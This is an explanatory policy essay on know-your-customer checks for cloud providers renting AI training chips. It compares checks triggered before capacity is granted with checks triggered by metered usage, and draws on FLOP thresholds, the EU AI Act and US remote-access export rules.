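# When to run enhanced checks on large cloud customers: before a training run or after the compute is used

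## How large cloud capacity is bought, and where a check can be placed

Training one of the most capable AI models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. Many AI developers rent those chips from a compute provider, usually a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google Cloud. Since 2023, researchers and the US government have proposed that providers look closely at any customer who obtains enough computing power, or compute, for a training run of that size. The provider could start its review when the customer asks for the chips or when a meter shows that the customer has used them. A customer can complete a whole training run between those two moments.

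Such reviews are modeled on the know-your-customer (KYC) checks used in banking, where many countries require banks to vet their clients and report suspicious transactions. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued for extending these checks to the cloud. They started from a gap in US export controls, which restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China but left Chinese companies free to rent the same chips remotely. Renting also gives a government more control than a chip sale does, because a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip. There was also a domestic motive, since a regulator may want to know which few firms are working at the frontier and can identify them by their heavy compute use.

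In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed rules of this kind for foreign customers. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, list the information providers would have to collect: names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers, IP addresses, and the identity of beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the customer). Providers would also have to report foreign customers' large training runs, including the expected compute and the planned start and completion dates. A run may not have begun when it is reported, and the provider would mostly have to take the customer's word for its compute and dates.

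The ordinary check at sign-up requires a name, an address and a working payment method. An enhanced check is a deeper review of the customer's identity, owners and purpose, known in finance as enhanced due diligence. Someone has to read documents and ask questions, which takes too much time to do for every account. A scheme therefore needs a threshold (the amount of compute or capacity at which the enhanced check becomes due) and a trigger (the event that starts it).

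### From chips to operations

Egan and Heim would set the threshold in total operations. The usual unit is FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations that a job performs. FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware performs them. Providers sell chips by time, so somebody has to convert:

FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

A chip's peak is its maximum rated speed. Utilisation is the share of that peak a job achieves. It stays well below 100% in large training runs because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

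Take the Nvidia H100, a common training chip, with a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and assume 34% utilisation. One chip running for one day (86,400 seconds) then performs

989 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 86,400 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

A natural target for the sum is 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Reaching it takes about 3.4 million H100-days, equivalent to running 38,000 chips for 90 days or 19,000 for 180 days.

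The result depends on the assumed peak rate, which varies with the precision of the arithmetic. The same chip runs about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a provider that used the 8-bit peak and kept utilisation at 34% would calculate about 19,000 chips for the same 90 days. A rule that sets a FLOP threshold but doesn't specify these inputs would apply to different customers at different providers.

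The formula also separates capacity from total compute. Holding 38,000 chips gives a customer capacity, which is a rate in FLOP/s. The total FLOP performed also depends on how long the customer runs the chips and how heavily it uses them.

### One purchase, from sign-up to invoice

Suppose that a company with no history at the provider wants those 38,000 H100s for 90 days.

It starts by opening an account. The provider learns a name, an address and the other basic details that, as Allison and Triolo note, cloud companies collect as a matter of course. It can turn the company away at no cost beyond a lost sale, and the company has used no compute. It could hardly use much yet anyway. An account comes with quotas, which are ceilings on how much of a resource it may run at once, and the starting ceilings for AI chips are low. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, in the edition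 for its China regions, puts the default at zero for the P family, the rented machines ("instances") that carry Nvidia's large training chips. Google Cloud sets separate GPU quotas for each chip model in each region, and gives new accounts a further ceiling on GPUs across all regions together. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip to which the H100 belongs.)

So the second step, in the textbook version, is to ask for a higher quota. The provider learns which chip the customer wants, where, and how many at once, but not for how long. A customer with a quota of 1,000 GPUs might run them for an afternoon or a year. Usage is still zero at this point, and the provider can still refuse. According to AWS's *Requesting a quota increase*, the system usually approves smaller increases automatically and passes larger ones to support staff, who can approve, deny or partly approve them.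 AWS tells customers to allow a couple of days. A higher quota lets the customer use more chips but doesn't guarantee that the data centre will have any free.

This looks like a good place for an enhanced check, because a person already reads the larger requests. But a growing customer may never make a request. EC2, the AWS service that rents out machines, raises on-demand quotas as usage grows, and AWS (2025) has since added a general feature that adjusts customers' quotas automatically in the same way. A check tied to the request would miss a customer whose quota rose automatically, so it would have to apply to every quota increase, whoever initiated it. A larger gap is that some of the products built for big training jobs don't require the customer to request a quota, as the next step shows.

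The form of purchase matters when a customer secures the chips. On-demand machines start at once if any are free, and the customer pays only while they run. Spot machines are spare capacity sold at a steep discount (up to 91% at Google Cloud). The provider can take them back at any moment, so they suit jobs that can survive an interruption. A reservation sets capacity aside for a stated period, and the customer pays for that period even if the machines sit idle. The longest arrangements are contracts for a year or several years, in which the customer commits to a quantity of capacity in return for a lower price. Sales teams negotiate the largest of these contracts privately, so these have no standard booking window.

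Google Cloud offers on-demand service only for "general GPUs", according to its *Capacity overview*. These exclude most of its H100 machines and all machines with Nvidia's later training chips (the H200, B200, GB200 and GB300). A customer who wants tightly connected training chips from Google Cloud has to reserve them, take spot capacity, or queue for "flex-start" machines, which run for at most a week. The table compares the main routes and also draws on AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* and Google Cloud's *Create a future reservation request in calendar mode*.

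| Route | How far ahead | Longest term | Size limit | Customer's GPU quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand (AWS) | Not booked | Open-ended | The quota | Needed |
| Spot (Google Cloud) | Not booked | Until the provider reclaims it | The quota | Separate "preemptible" quota |
| Flex-start (Google Cloud) | Starts when chips come free | 7 days | The quota | Preemptible quota |
| Capacity Blocks (AWS) | 30 minutes to 8 weeks | 182 days | 64 machines per block, 256 in all | Does not apply |
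| Calendar mode (Google Cloud) | At least 87 hours; availability shown 60 days ahead | 90 days | 80 machines per request | Not needed |
| Capacity blocks over 90 days (Google Cloud) | Arranged with the account team | As agreed | As agreed | Google raises it after the deal |

Both companies also sell reservations with longer booking windows, but these mostly exclude the chips relevant here. AWS customers can book future-dated reservations up to 120 days ahead, but only for certain machine families, which do not include the P series. Google Cloud customers can request a start date up to a year away, according to its *About future reservation requests*, but not for A3 Ultra, A4 or A4X machines, which carry H200 and newer chips.

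Without speaking to anyone, a customer can reserve at most 256 instances at AWS for any given date, counted across all the accounts in one AWS organisation. AWS equates 64 instances with 512 GPUs, so the limit is 2,048 GPUs. If they were H100s and ran for the full 182 days at 34% utilisation, they would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a ninth of the 10²⁶ threshold. A single calendar-mode request at Google, for 80 eight-GPU machines over 90 days, comes to less than 2% of the threshold. Faster chips would raise both figures, and AWS already sells Capacity Blocks of Nvidia's newer B200 and B300. Still, on these limits the company that wants 38,000 H100s has to negotiate with a sales team, and an enhanced check could be made part of that negotiation. If the threshold were 10²⁵, a customer could just about reach it through self-service, with no negotiation to attach a check to.

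By the time the provider and customer sign a contract, the provider knows the chip type, the number of chips and the dates, and the customer hasn't used any of the compute yet. The provider can work out the most compute the customer could use. For example, 38,000 H100s running at full peak for 90 days would perform about 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But the provider doesn't know what the customer will run unless it asks.

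Providers already review some reservation requests at this stage, but for a different purpose from an enhanced check. *Concepts for Amazon EC2 Capacity Reservations* says that AWS takes about five days to assess a future-dated request. It lists forecast supply, the length of the commitment, how early the request was made and its size as factors, but not the customer's identity. Google also takes about five days to review a standard future reservation. An enhanced check could run alongside these reviews without delaying the customer, if it took no longer. The self-service products for training chips don't allow that much time. Google approves a valid calendar-mode request within a minute, and an AWS Capacity Block can begin half an hour after the customer first sees it on offer. Depending on the product, a customer may reserve capacity eight weeks or thirty minutes in advance.

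Refusing a customer becomes more expensive after booking. Under AWS's *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing*, the customer pays the full price up front and cannot cancel. Google locks a standard future reservation 56 days before it starts, and the customer cannot withdraw after that. AWS is more flexible with future-dated reservations, which customers can cancel, sometimes for a charge (*Amazon EC2 Future-dated Capacity Reservations Now Supports Cancellation*, 2026). These terms bind the customer. A provider that refused the customer during this period would have to either refund the money or keep it for a service it had withheld, and would want a contract clause covering the case.

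The next place for a check is delivery, the provider's last chance to refuse before the customer has used any of the new chips. For a standard future reservation, Google begins setting capacity aside 24 hours before the start date. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule that would apply at this point, under which the provider withholds above-threshold compute until the developer proves that it has taken the required regulatory steps, such as notifying the government of the run. The provider knows little more at delivery than it did when it signed, apart from what the customer has told it since.

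Once the job is running, the 38,000 chips perform about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, a little over 1% of the threshold, so the customer would complete about 5.5% of the run during a five-day enhanced check. The provider now has usage data as well as the customer's promises. Heim and colleagues judge that providers can probably tell large-scale training from inference (running a finished model to answer queries) using data they already hold, and can estimate how much compute a large job has used. Providers cannot confirm what data the customer is training on without seeing the code or the data itself. An account's total compute also doesn't show whether one model has crossed the threshold, since the customer might be training several smaller ones. Heim and colleagues suggest that the customer explain its usage and the provider check the explanation against its records. The provider can still cut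 the customer off, or cap or hold its capacity during a check, but it can no longer prevent the computation already done.

The last point at which a provider can place a check is the invoice. Providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations, so Egan and Heim consider a total-compute threshold easy to administer. The conversion still needs a figure for utilisation, because an idle chip costs the customer the same as one running at full capacity. AWS's bills for Capacity Blocks separate used from unused time, but they count time as used whenever a machine is running, however little work it does. A check at the invoice may also come too late. AWS meters on-demand machines by the second, so a provider could total the usage every day. If it waited for a monthly bill, the company in this example would have performed about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of the threshold,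 before the first check. By the third bill the run would be over, and the provider could refuse only the next one.

There are three positions on which of these moments should start the enhanced check. An advance trigger starts it at the quota request, the reservation or the contract, before the customer uses the compute. A metered trigger starts it when recorded usage reaches the threshold. A forecast trigger starts it when usage so far and the customer's current capacity imply that the customer will soon cross the threshold.

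## The case for checking before capacity is granted

If the provider turns the example company away before delivering the 38,000 H100s, it prevents the whole run, at least on its own machines, and loses only the sale. If it waits until metered use reaches 10²⁶ operations, the customer will already have finished a run of the size that worries regulators. A lower metered threshold would reduce the problem, but some training would still happen before the customer reached it.

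The training also produces files that the customer can copy, and none of these exist before the provider delivers the compute. As a run proceeds, developers save checkpoints, which are files that record the job's state so that it can resume later. At two bytes each, the parameters of a trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry out of a data centre in under half an hour. A customer who has copied these files already has the model, or can resume the run elsewhere, even if the provider then closes the account.

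In August 2026, a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI firms legally rent Nvidia chips overseas, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026). The agency's findings could shape the rules for later models, but it was too late for them to affect the training of Kimi K3.

Customers also have more reason to cooperate with an enhanced check before they receive compute. The check relies mostly on documents that only the customer has, such as ownership records and a description of the project. A customer waiting for chips wants to supply these quickly, while one whose job is already running can keep training as it delays, unless the provider threatens to interrupt the job. The US government used the same leverage over chip exports in January 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it agreed to consider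 sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, but only where the exports met strict conditions, including know-your-customer and remote-access safeguards.

The drawback of checking in advance is that a customer in a hurry may say whatever gets its request approved. A provider can compare ownership papers with company registers, but it has no training activity yet to compare with the customer's stated plans. An advance check is therefore much better at establishing who the customer is than what the customer will do.

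### Withholding compute until the developer shows proof

The withholding rule that Heim and colleagues propose could avoid this weakness. Before the provider delivers above-threshold compute, the developer would have to prove that it has notified the government of the run or, where the law requires approval, that it has obtained it. The provider would have to confirm that the document offered as proof is genuine and belongs to this customer before releasing the compute. It wouldn't have to judge whether the planned model is dangerous or whether the plan is honest.

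The proposal is meant to fix a weakness in reporting duties that fall on developers alone. Governments depend heavily on AI companies to report on themselves, and Heim and colleagues think the companies have growing reasons to obscure the results. A developer can ignore a duty to notify and start training, and the government may not learn of the run for months. If the provider must see the notification before granting capacity, a developer that skips it can't get the compute.

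Withholding compute is the last of several steps. Providers would first keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, then verify identities and some facts about the work, and only then restrict customers who break the rules. Executive Order 14110 had begun the first step, but only for foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to include domestic customers at the frontier and add the later steps. One of their precedents is aviation, where airlines keep passenger records, verify identities and deny boarding for specified violations. The comparison suits an advance trigger because removing a passenger mid-flight means landing the plane, which is more disruptive than leaving a seat empty.

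Two gaps limit what withholding compute can achieve. Some of the leading developers run their own data centres or belong to the same group as their provider, so no outside seller can refuse them. Heim and colleagues would also apply the rules to companies that supply their own compute. A refused customer can also go to a provider in a country without the rule, and Heim and colleagues say the scheme's success depends on many countries adopting it. Switching is particularly easy after an advance refusal, because a customer who hasn't started has no data to move and no half-finished job to rebuild.

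The rule also depends on there being a notification duty, because the proof has to refer to one. Executive Order 14110 imposed such a duty in the United States until it was revoked, and the European Union has one in force.

### The EU's duty to notify

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, puts extra obligations on developers of general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model has the capabilities to qualify if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, notes that this cumulative count includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as the main training run, while most estimates of training compute cover only the main run.

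Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The company with 38,000 H100s would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on about the ninth day of its run. If the two weeks started only then, the company could wait until day 23 to notify, after using 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the two weeks start as soon as the company knows the model will meet the condition, so the deadline can fall before training begins.

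The legislators reasoned in recital 112 of the Act's preamble that a developer can know before training ends whether a general-purpose model will cross the threshold, because training one takes considerable planning, including allocating compute up front. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a developer should estimate the model's total training compute before starting the large pre-training run, and notify within two weeks if the estimate is over the threshold. The developer may use the chip-based formula given earlier. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also lists among compute's attractions for regulators that it can be estimated before training and verified afterwards. The ability to verify it afterwards supports the case for meters as much as the case for advance checks.

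This duty falls on the company that develops the model, which Article 52 of the Act calls the "provider". A cloud company that only rents out the chips has no duty under the article to notify anyone, question its customer or withhold anything. The developer doesn't need permission to train and may do so while the Commission reads the notification.

The EU has accepted one premise of the case for advance checks, that a developer who reserves compute for a model knows roughly how much training it will do. The Act does not depend on the cloud company being able to work this out from the booking. A provider could apply the rule that Heim and colleagues propose by asking for a copy of the developer's EU notification before granting access to the chips. But a developer that settled its training plan last week would still be within the two-week notification period, so a provider that insisted on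 a copy at that point could turn away a customer who had broken no law.

### The US threshold on capacity

The United States has since added something close to an advance trigger to its export rules, and this one does apply to companies that rent out chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that those rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since November 19, 2026, narrows that exemption considerably.

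Under the rule, anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a group of countries under a US arms embargo that includes China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP).

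TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate. The definition is in a technical note to the export-control entry for advanced chips, as Pillsbury, another law firm, notes. In simplified form it comes to this:

TPP = peak rate in trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

An H100's TPP is about 15,800 in 16-bit arithmetic (989 × 16). It is the same in 8-bit arithmetic, because the speed doubles while the bit length halves, so a TPP threshold doesn't depend on which precision a provider assumes. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips, so an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000 is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

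At 34% utilisation, 760 H100s perform about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP a day, so they would need a little over 12 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Even at full peak speed, which no real training job sustains, they would need more than four years. The table compares the threshold with some of the purchases described earlier, assuming 34% utilisation throughout.

| Capacity | H100s | Aggregate TPP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
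|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar-mode request at Google Cloud | 640 | 10 million | 18 months | 15 years |
| US rule of November 2026 | 760 | 12 million | 15 months | 12 years |
| Self-service limit for Capacity Blocks at AWS | 2,048 | 32 million | 5.5 months | 4.6 years |
| Enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in 180 days | 19,000 | 300 million | 18 days | 180 days |
| Enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | 38,000 | 600 million | 9 days | 90 days |

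The threshold is one-fiftieth of what the example company wants, and a customer could exceed it at AWS without talking to a salesperson. It makes more sense given the rule's purpose, which is to keep data centres from getting enough chips for "training or running" advanced models. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one at the frontier. Using the same threshold for enhanced checks on frontier training would therefore mean checking a great many customers who could not train a frontier model.

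A capacity threshold aimed at frontier training would have to assume a length for the training run. Dividing 10²⁶ FLOP by a run of 180 days gives about 300 million TPP, 25 times the American figure. A developer could then run half that capacity for a year without reaching the threshold, while a customer who rented 38,000 H100s for a single afternoon would far exceed it after performing only about 0.2% of 10²⁶ FLOP. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the long, slow training runs, but also more harmless short jobs.

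### What the seller has to know

The licence requirement depends on "knowledge" at the time of the transaction, but a seller usually can't avoid it by not asking questions. US export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and the authorities may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. If a chip seller's customer has already signed a large Chinese tenant, the seller can't claim ignorance on the grounds that it never asked for the tenant list.

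In practice, the standard requires what amounts to an enhanced check before the chips are shipped. Bureau of Industry and Security officials require data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including on direct or indirect ownership, and they review licence applications case by case.

The rule also covers changes after the sale, because the seller's knowledge on the day of sale would matter little if the data centre could then change its tenants freely. Suppose an operator in Norway buys 5,000 H100s for European customers. It needs no licence under this part of the rule. A year later, a company with a Chinese parent asks to rent 1,000 of them, or about 15.8 million TPP. The operator now needs a licence to supply them, even though the chips haven't moved. Morrison Foerster notes that this holds whether or not the party that has the chips took part in the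 original sale. Data centres that were already supplying such customers when the rule came out have 90 days to obtain a licence. The operator's duty therefore lasts for the life of the chips and applies again each time a new tenant arrives or, presumably, a Chinese company buys an existing tenant.

If the same customer asked for 700 H100s, it would stay under the threshold. If two such customers each asked for 700, the outcome would depend on whether the operator has to add them together. Morrison Foerster describe the threshold as applying to compute for "companies" in the plural, while Wiley describe it as compute for "an entity". Morrison Foerster advise the industry to comment on the threshold and on how the rule adds capacity together. This matters to small customers because, if the operator has to add all its Chinese tenants together, a tenant with 50 chips could push the total over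 the threshold and the operator would need a licence.

Sellers have responded by refusing more than the rule requires. Within about a week of its taking effect, companies that sell Nvidia chips told neoclouds (firms that rent out AI computing capacity) that they would supply no GPUs if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report that Stan summarised in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (2026). The rule allows up to 12 million TPP without a licence, and Nvidia's own limit had been half of a customer's GPUs. A seller has reason to choose zero, because wrongly accepting a buyer could bring penalties, while wrongly refusing one loses a single order and leaves the chips free to offer to someone else. Sellers lose little by refusing, which is the best argument for an advance trigger, but it also encourages them to refuse people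 they could lawfully serve.

A refusal can also cost the buyer money even when no job is running. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relays reports that Dell and Supermicro have told customers in Southeast Asia that they cannot ship servers already on order, and that banks have put loans for related projects on hold. The remote-access threshold is only part of the cause, because the same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for companies with a US headquarters or parent. Still, a buyer who has borrowed money and leased a building in reliance on an order loses a lot if the refusal comes between contract and delivery. That is a reason to run the check before signing and confirm the result at delivery.

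The rule also has a large loophole. According to Nanos and colleagues, Chinese companies may still lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A scheme intended to identify everyone capable of a frontier training run would need a wider scope.

### Start-ups, open-ended contracts and small steps

A wait of several days is harder on a start-up than on an established company, and how many start-ups have to wait depends mostly on the threshold. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, the run on 38,000 H100s would cost about $205 million, which nearly no young company could afford. Heim and colleagues expect their measures to affect customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. At the American threshold of 760 H100s, the chips would cost about $1.4 million a month at the same rate, which plenty of well-funded start-ups could afford, so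 advance checks would spare small companies only if the threshold were higher.

A customer who has to wait can also lose the chips. If a check delays the purchase of a self-service Capacity Block by five days, someone else will probably have taken the block. The obvious remedy is to separate the check from the purchase. A customer who expects to need a lot of compute would apply for clearance early, perhaps when opening an account, and the provider would honour the result for a fixed period. US export rules have taken this approach with data centres that buy chips. The government vets an operator once as a "validated end user", and the operator can then receive shipments without a separate licence for each. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide chip controls that BIS never enforced and has since rescinded, would have split that programme in two, according to Kelley Drye's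 *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*.

Advance clearance works well for checking identity and ownership, which change slowly. Newcomers would still be at some disadvantage, because an established customer could book in minutes while a new one waited, at least the first time. Some start-ups also don't know they need a thousand chips until the week they need them, so they may not have sought clearance in advance.

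Under a framework contract, a customer may commit to three years of capacity without naming a single project, so a provider that asks at signing what the customer will train in the third year will get a guess. The provider could instead establish at signing who the customer is and who owns it, then ask for the project and proof of notification before it releases enough chips for an above-threshold run. The condition that Heim and colleagues propose works with this arrangement because the provider can withhold compute long after signing. The American rule mostly avoids the problem, since the operator can learn where a customer is headquartered and how large its allocation is without knowing of any project.

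The American rule does depend on purpose in one respect, because it exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which products or posts to show users of shops and social media. A data centre could supply 5,000 H100s to a Chinese retailer for recommendations without a licence. If the retailer then used the same chips to train a language model, the operator would be in breach, but its sales records wouldn't show this because the retailer would have made no new request and signed no new contract. Sales records also wouldn't show when a customer who took capacity to serve an existing model later switched it to training. A provider can require customers by contract to report the switch, but it has to look at usage to find out whether they have complied.

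Capacity that grows in small steps is easier to deal with. A customer who adds 100 H100s a week has 800 after eight weeks without ever making a request that looked large. The provider should compare the customer's total with the threshold after every increase, including automatic ones. Under a threshold of 12 million TPP, a customer with 700 H100s would trigger the check by asking for 60 more.

Export rules already add up capacity in several ways. The November 2026 rule counts "linked data centres", which are networked to work as one, together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a tenant across several sites. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted small purchases up to a limit per calendar year, which Kelley Drye put at 26.9 million TPP for each buyer, or about 1,700 H100s, in any number of shipments. A buyer could therefore take 1,700 in December and another 1,700 in January.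 For certain transactions above a cumulative 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, the same rule required the buyer's written commitments to reach BIS before the first shipment, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. This is closer to an advance trigger, because the government looks at the planned total instead of waiting for the instalments to add up. Because BIS never enforced the rule, nobody knows how honestly buyers would have stated their plans.

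All of these methods work only if somebody can see the customer's total compute. A provider can combine a customer's accounts if it knows who owns them, which is one more reason to ask about beneficial owners early, but it can't see what the customer rents elsewhere. If two providers each supplied 500 H100s to the same company, both would be well under 12 million TPP, and only an authority that received reports from both could add up the compute.

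## The case for triggering checks on metered usage

Setting a capacity threshold requires an assumption about how long a customer will run its chips, which a metered threshold avoids. A capacity threshold designed for 180-day runs would flag a customer who rents 38,000 H100s for an afternoon but miss a developer who runs 9,500 without a break for a year. A metered trigger set at 10²⁶ FLOP would flag only the developer.

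Checks triggered by metered usage also apply only to customers who have used a great deal of compute. At the $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $21 million and 10²⁶ about $210 million, which is too much to spend by accident. A start-up that obtains a large quota as a precaution and never uses it would face no enhanced check, and the provider would have fewer cases to review.

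Checks on metered usage also give the provider better evidence. In an advance check, the provider has to guess at the customer's intentions or take its word for them. By the time a metered check starts, the provider has its own record of which machines ran and for how long, which the customer could hardly falsify without breaking into the provider's systems. Both sides have a reason to keep that record accurate, since customers dispute overcharges and providers lose money if they undercharge. Providers have usage records for every paying customer, but they don't have identity documents for all of them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2024 proposal on cloud customers, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), summarises what companies said in a consultation that began in 2021. They reported that providers collected no uniform set of data before opening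 an account, though they normally required an email address and a payment method.

Even a record made too late to stop a training run can help investigators find out who trained a model and hold them liable. The January 2024 proposal would have required providers to keep identity records, including the IP addresses from which customers managed their accounts, for at least two years after an account closed or the customer last used it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted law enforcement to have access to these records if it later suspected the account of hosting malicious activity. Old usage logs could also help a data centre defend a past deployment by showing who used its chips and when. Morrison Foerster notes that the export rule of November 2026 came with contestable assertions about the legal status of past deployments in which companies from China and other restricted countries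 had remote access.

However, attribution is reliable only if the customer's identity is accurate. If the customer signed up under a false name, the log links 10²⁶ operations to a company that doesn't exist. Some companies and groups that answered the earlier consultation thought malicious actors could get around identity checks altogether. A provider that leaves its enhanced check until later therefore needs a reasonably strict ordinary check at the start.

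### From usage log to enhanced check

A metered trigger uses data that the provider mostly has already. The provider logs the type of each machine, when it started and stopped, and which account ran it. It converts the chip-hours to FLOP with the formula given earlier and adds the result to the customer's running total. When the total crosses the threshold, a reviewer opens an enhanced check.

The rule has to specify when, if ever, the running total resets. If it reset with each monthly bill, the company with 38,000 H100s would never set off a 10²⁶ trigger, because it performs only about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. A total that never reset would eventually trigger checks on every large customer. A company that used 10,000 H100s only to answer queries would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 11 months, if the provider assumed 34% utilisation for every job. A rolling 12-month total is a reasonable compromise,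 since a customer would have to average about 9,400 H100s to reach the trigger. The provider would still have to separate training from inference, which Heim and colleagues think it can probably do, or accept checking some customers who train nothing.

Delay enters in metering, in aggregation and in review. Usage records take time to reach whoever keeps the total: a day if the provider collects them daily, up to a month if it waits for the bill. Aggregation takes longer when a customer uses several accounts, subsidiaries or resellers, because someone has to establish that they belong together. Then the enhanced check has its own lead time, the days from start to decision. The customer goes on computing throughout, so by the time the provider decides, the total has passed the threshold by

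overshoot = FLOP per day × days of delay

Suppose metering takes one day, aggregation two and review five. The company with 38,000 H100s would overshoot a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold by 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 9%. A customer with 100,000 H100s would overshoot it by 23%. The same delay therefore matters more for the largest customers, which the scheme is meant to check.

The provider can estimate FLOP from the hours a customer rents or measure what the chips are doing. An estimate from hours needs only the billing record and an assumed utilisation, but that assumption can be badly wrong. If the provider assumed 34% and a customer with 38,000 H100s achieved 45%, the customer would pass 10²⁶ on day 69, but the provider's estimate would not reach that figure until day 91. Assuming peak speed avoids late detection, but a customer running at 34% would then set off the trigger on day 31, after performing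 only a third of the threshold. Counters on the chip that record how busy its arithmetic units are would give a closer figure and exclude idle machines, but customers can interfere with them more easily. In the kind of service the January 2024 proposal covered, the customer "has control over the operating systems, storage, and any deployed applications", so it could switch off or alter any counter that reports through its own operating system. It probably makes sense to use hours for the trigger and activity data in the review, where a customer who thinks the estimate is too high can offer its own logs.

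### Checking a finished model before its release

Whether a check after training comes too late depends on whether the danger comes from training a model or from using it. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wrote in their comment on the January 2024 proposal that the harm a large model causes depends largely on how people use it, which nobody knows until someone deploys it. They questioned why the government wanted to monitor training more than deployment, and suggested that identifying deployments on cloud platforms might target malicious activity more precisely, if it was technically feasible. Criminals may not need to train a model at all, and the analysts cited cybercriminals who had used Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download.

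If the harm comes from release or use, a provider or regulator could wait until after training to check the customer, as long as they did so before deployment. A rule could limit this to some models by setting two thresholds. Above the upper one, nobody could train a model without special permission. Between the two, inspectors would follow the run and could pause it. Below the lower one, evaluators could wait until training had finished, provided nobody had yet connected the model to people or to computer systems it might attack.

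A metered trigger fits only the bottom tier of such a scheme. Inspectors who have to follow a run from its first day need notice before it starts, which a meter can't provide. Even in the bottom tier, the provider can't guarantee the condition about deployment. The customer can copy the model out of the data centre on the day training ends, or run it privately on the same machines, and neither would look like a public release. The argument is therefore strongest for a developer that has announced a product and has a launch date to meet, and weak for a customer that wants the model for itself.

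### What the January 2024 proposal would have required

BIS's January 2024 proposal was about training runs, but its reporting requirement could apply well before any training began. The proposal applied to US providers of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), which rent out basic resources such as processing and storage for customers to run their own software on. Under section 7.308, a provider would have had to report to the Commerce Department whenever it had "knowledge" of a covered transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person. A transaction was covered if it "results or could result in the training of a large AI model" with capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber activity. Section 7.301 defined these terms.

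| Term | Definition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction | "any transfer of value including any of the following, whether proposed or completed", followed by a list that includes sales, investments and mergers | A deal might count before anyone has signed it |
| Training run | "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power" | Fine-tuning counts as well as the main run |
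| Large AI model of concern | "any AI model with the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model", or with other worrying technical parameters, that could aid or automate malicious cyber activity | The provider needs technical conditions that BIS left to later rules |
| Knowledge | The definition in the export regulations | Awareness of a high probability is enough |

Executive Order 14110 used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a powerful general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security. BIS said the later rules might set a limit on the compute used to pre-train a model, but the proposal did not include one.

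The phrase "could result in" does cover transactions made before a training run. In the first of the proposal's four examples, a foreign corporation proposes to train a qualifying model and signs an agreement with a US provider. The transaction is covered at that point, before any compute is used. In the second example, a US company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own computing infrastructure. That transaction is covered if the investor has reason to believe the recipient intends to use the credits to train such a model, even though the recipient might not use them for months.

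Read literally, the phrase would also have covered a foreign customer who rents 38,000 H100s for 90 days without saying why, because the provider would know that this is enough compute for a frontier run. BIS's introduction supports that reading, since it refers to transactions that "could allow that foreign person to train" a model of concern. But all four examples involve a plan to train a model, not just a large purchase. It is also unclear whether an enquiry alone would have counted, because the definition of a transaction includes proposed ones, while the reporting period started with a transaction "occurring".

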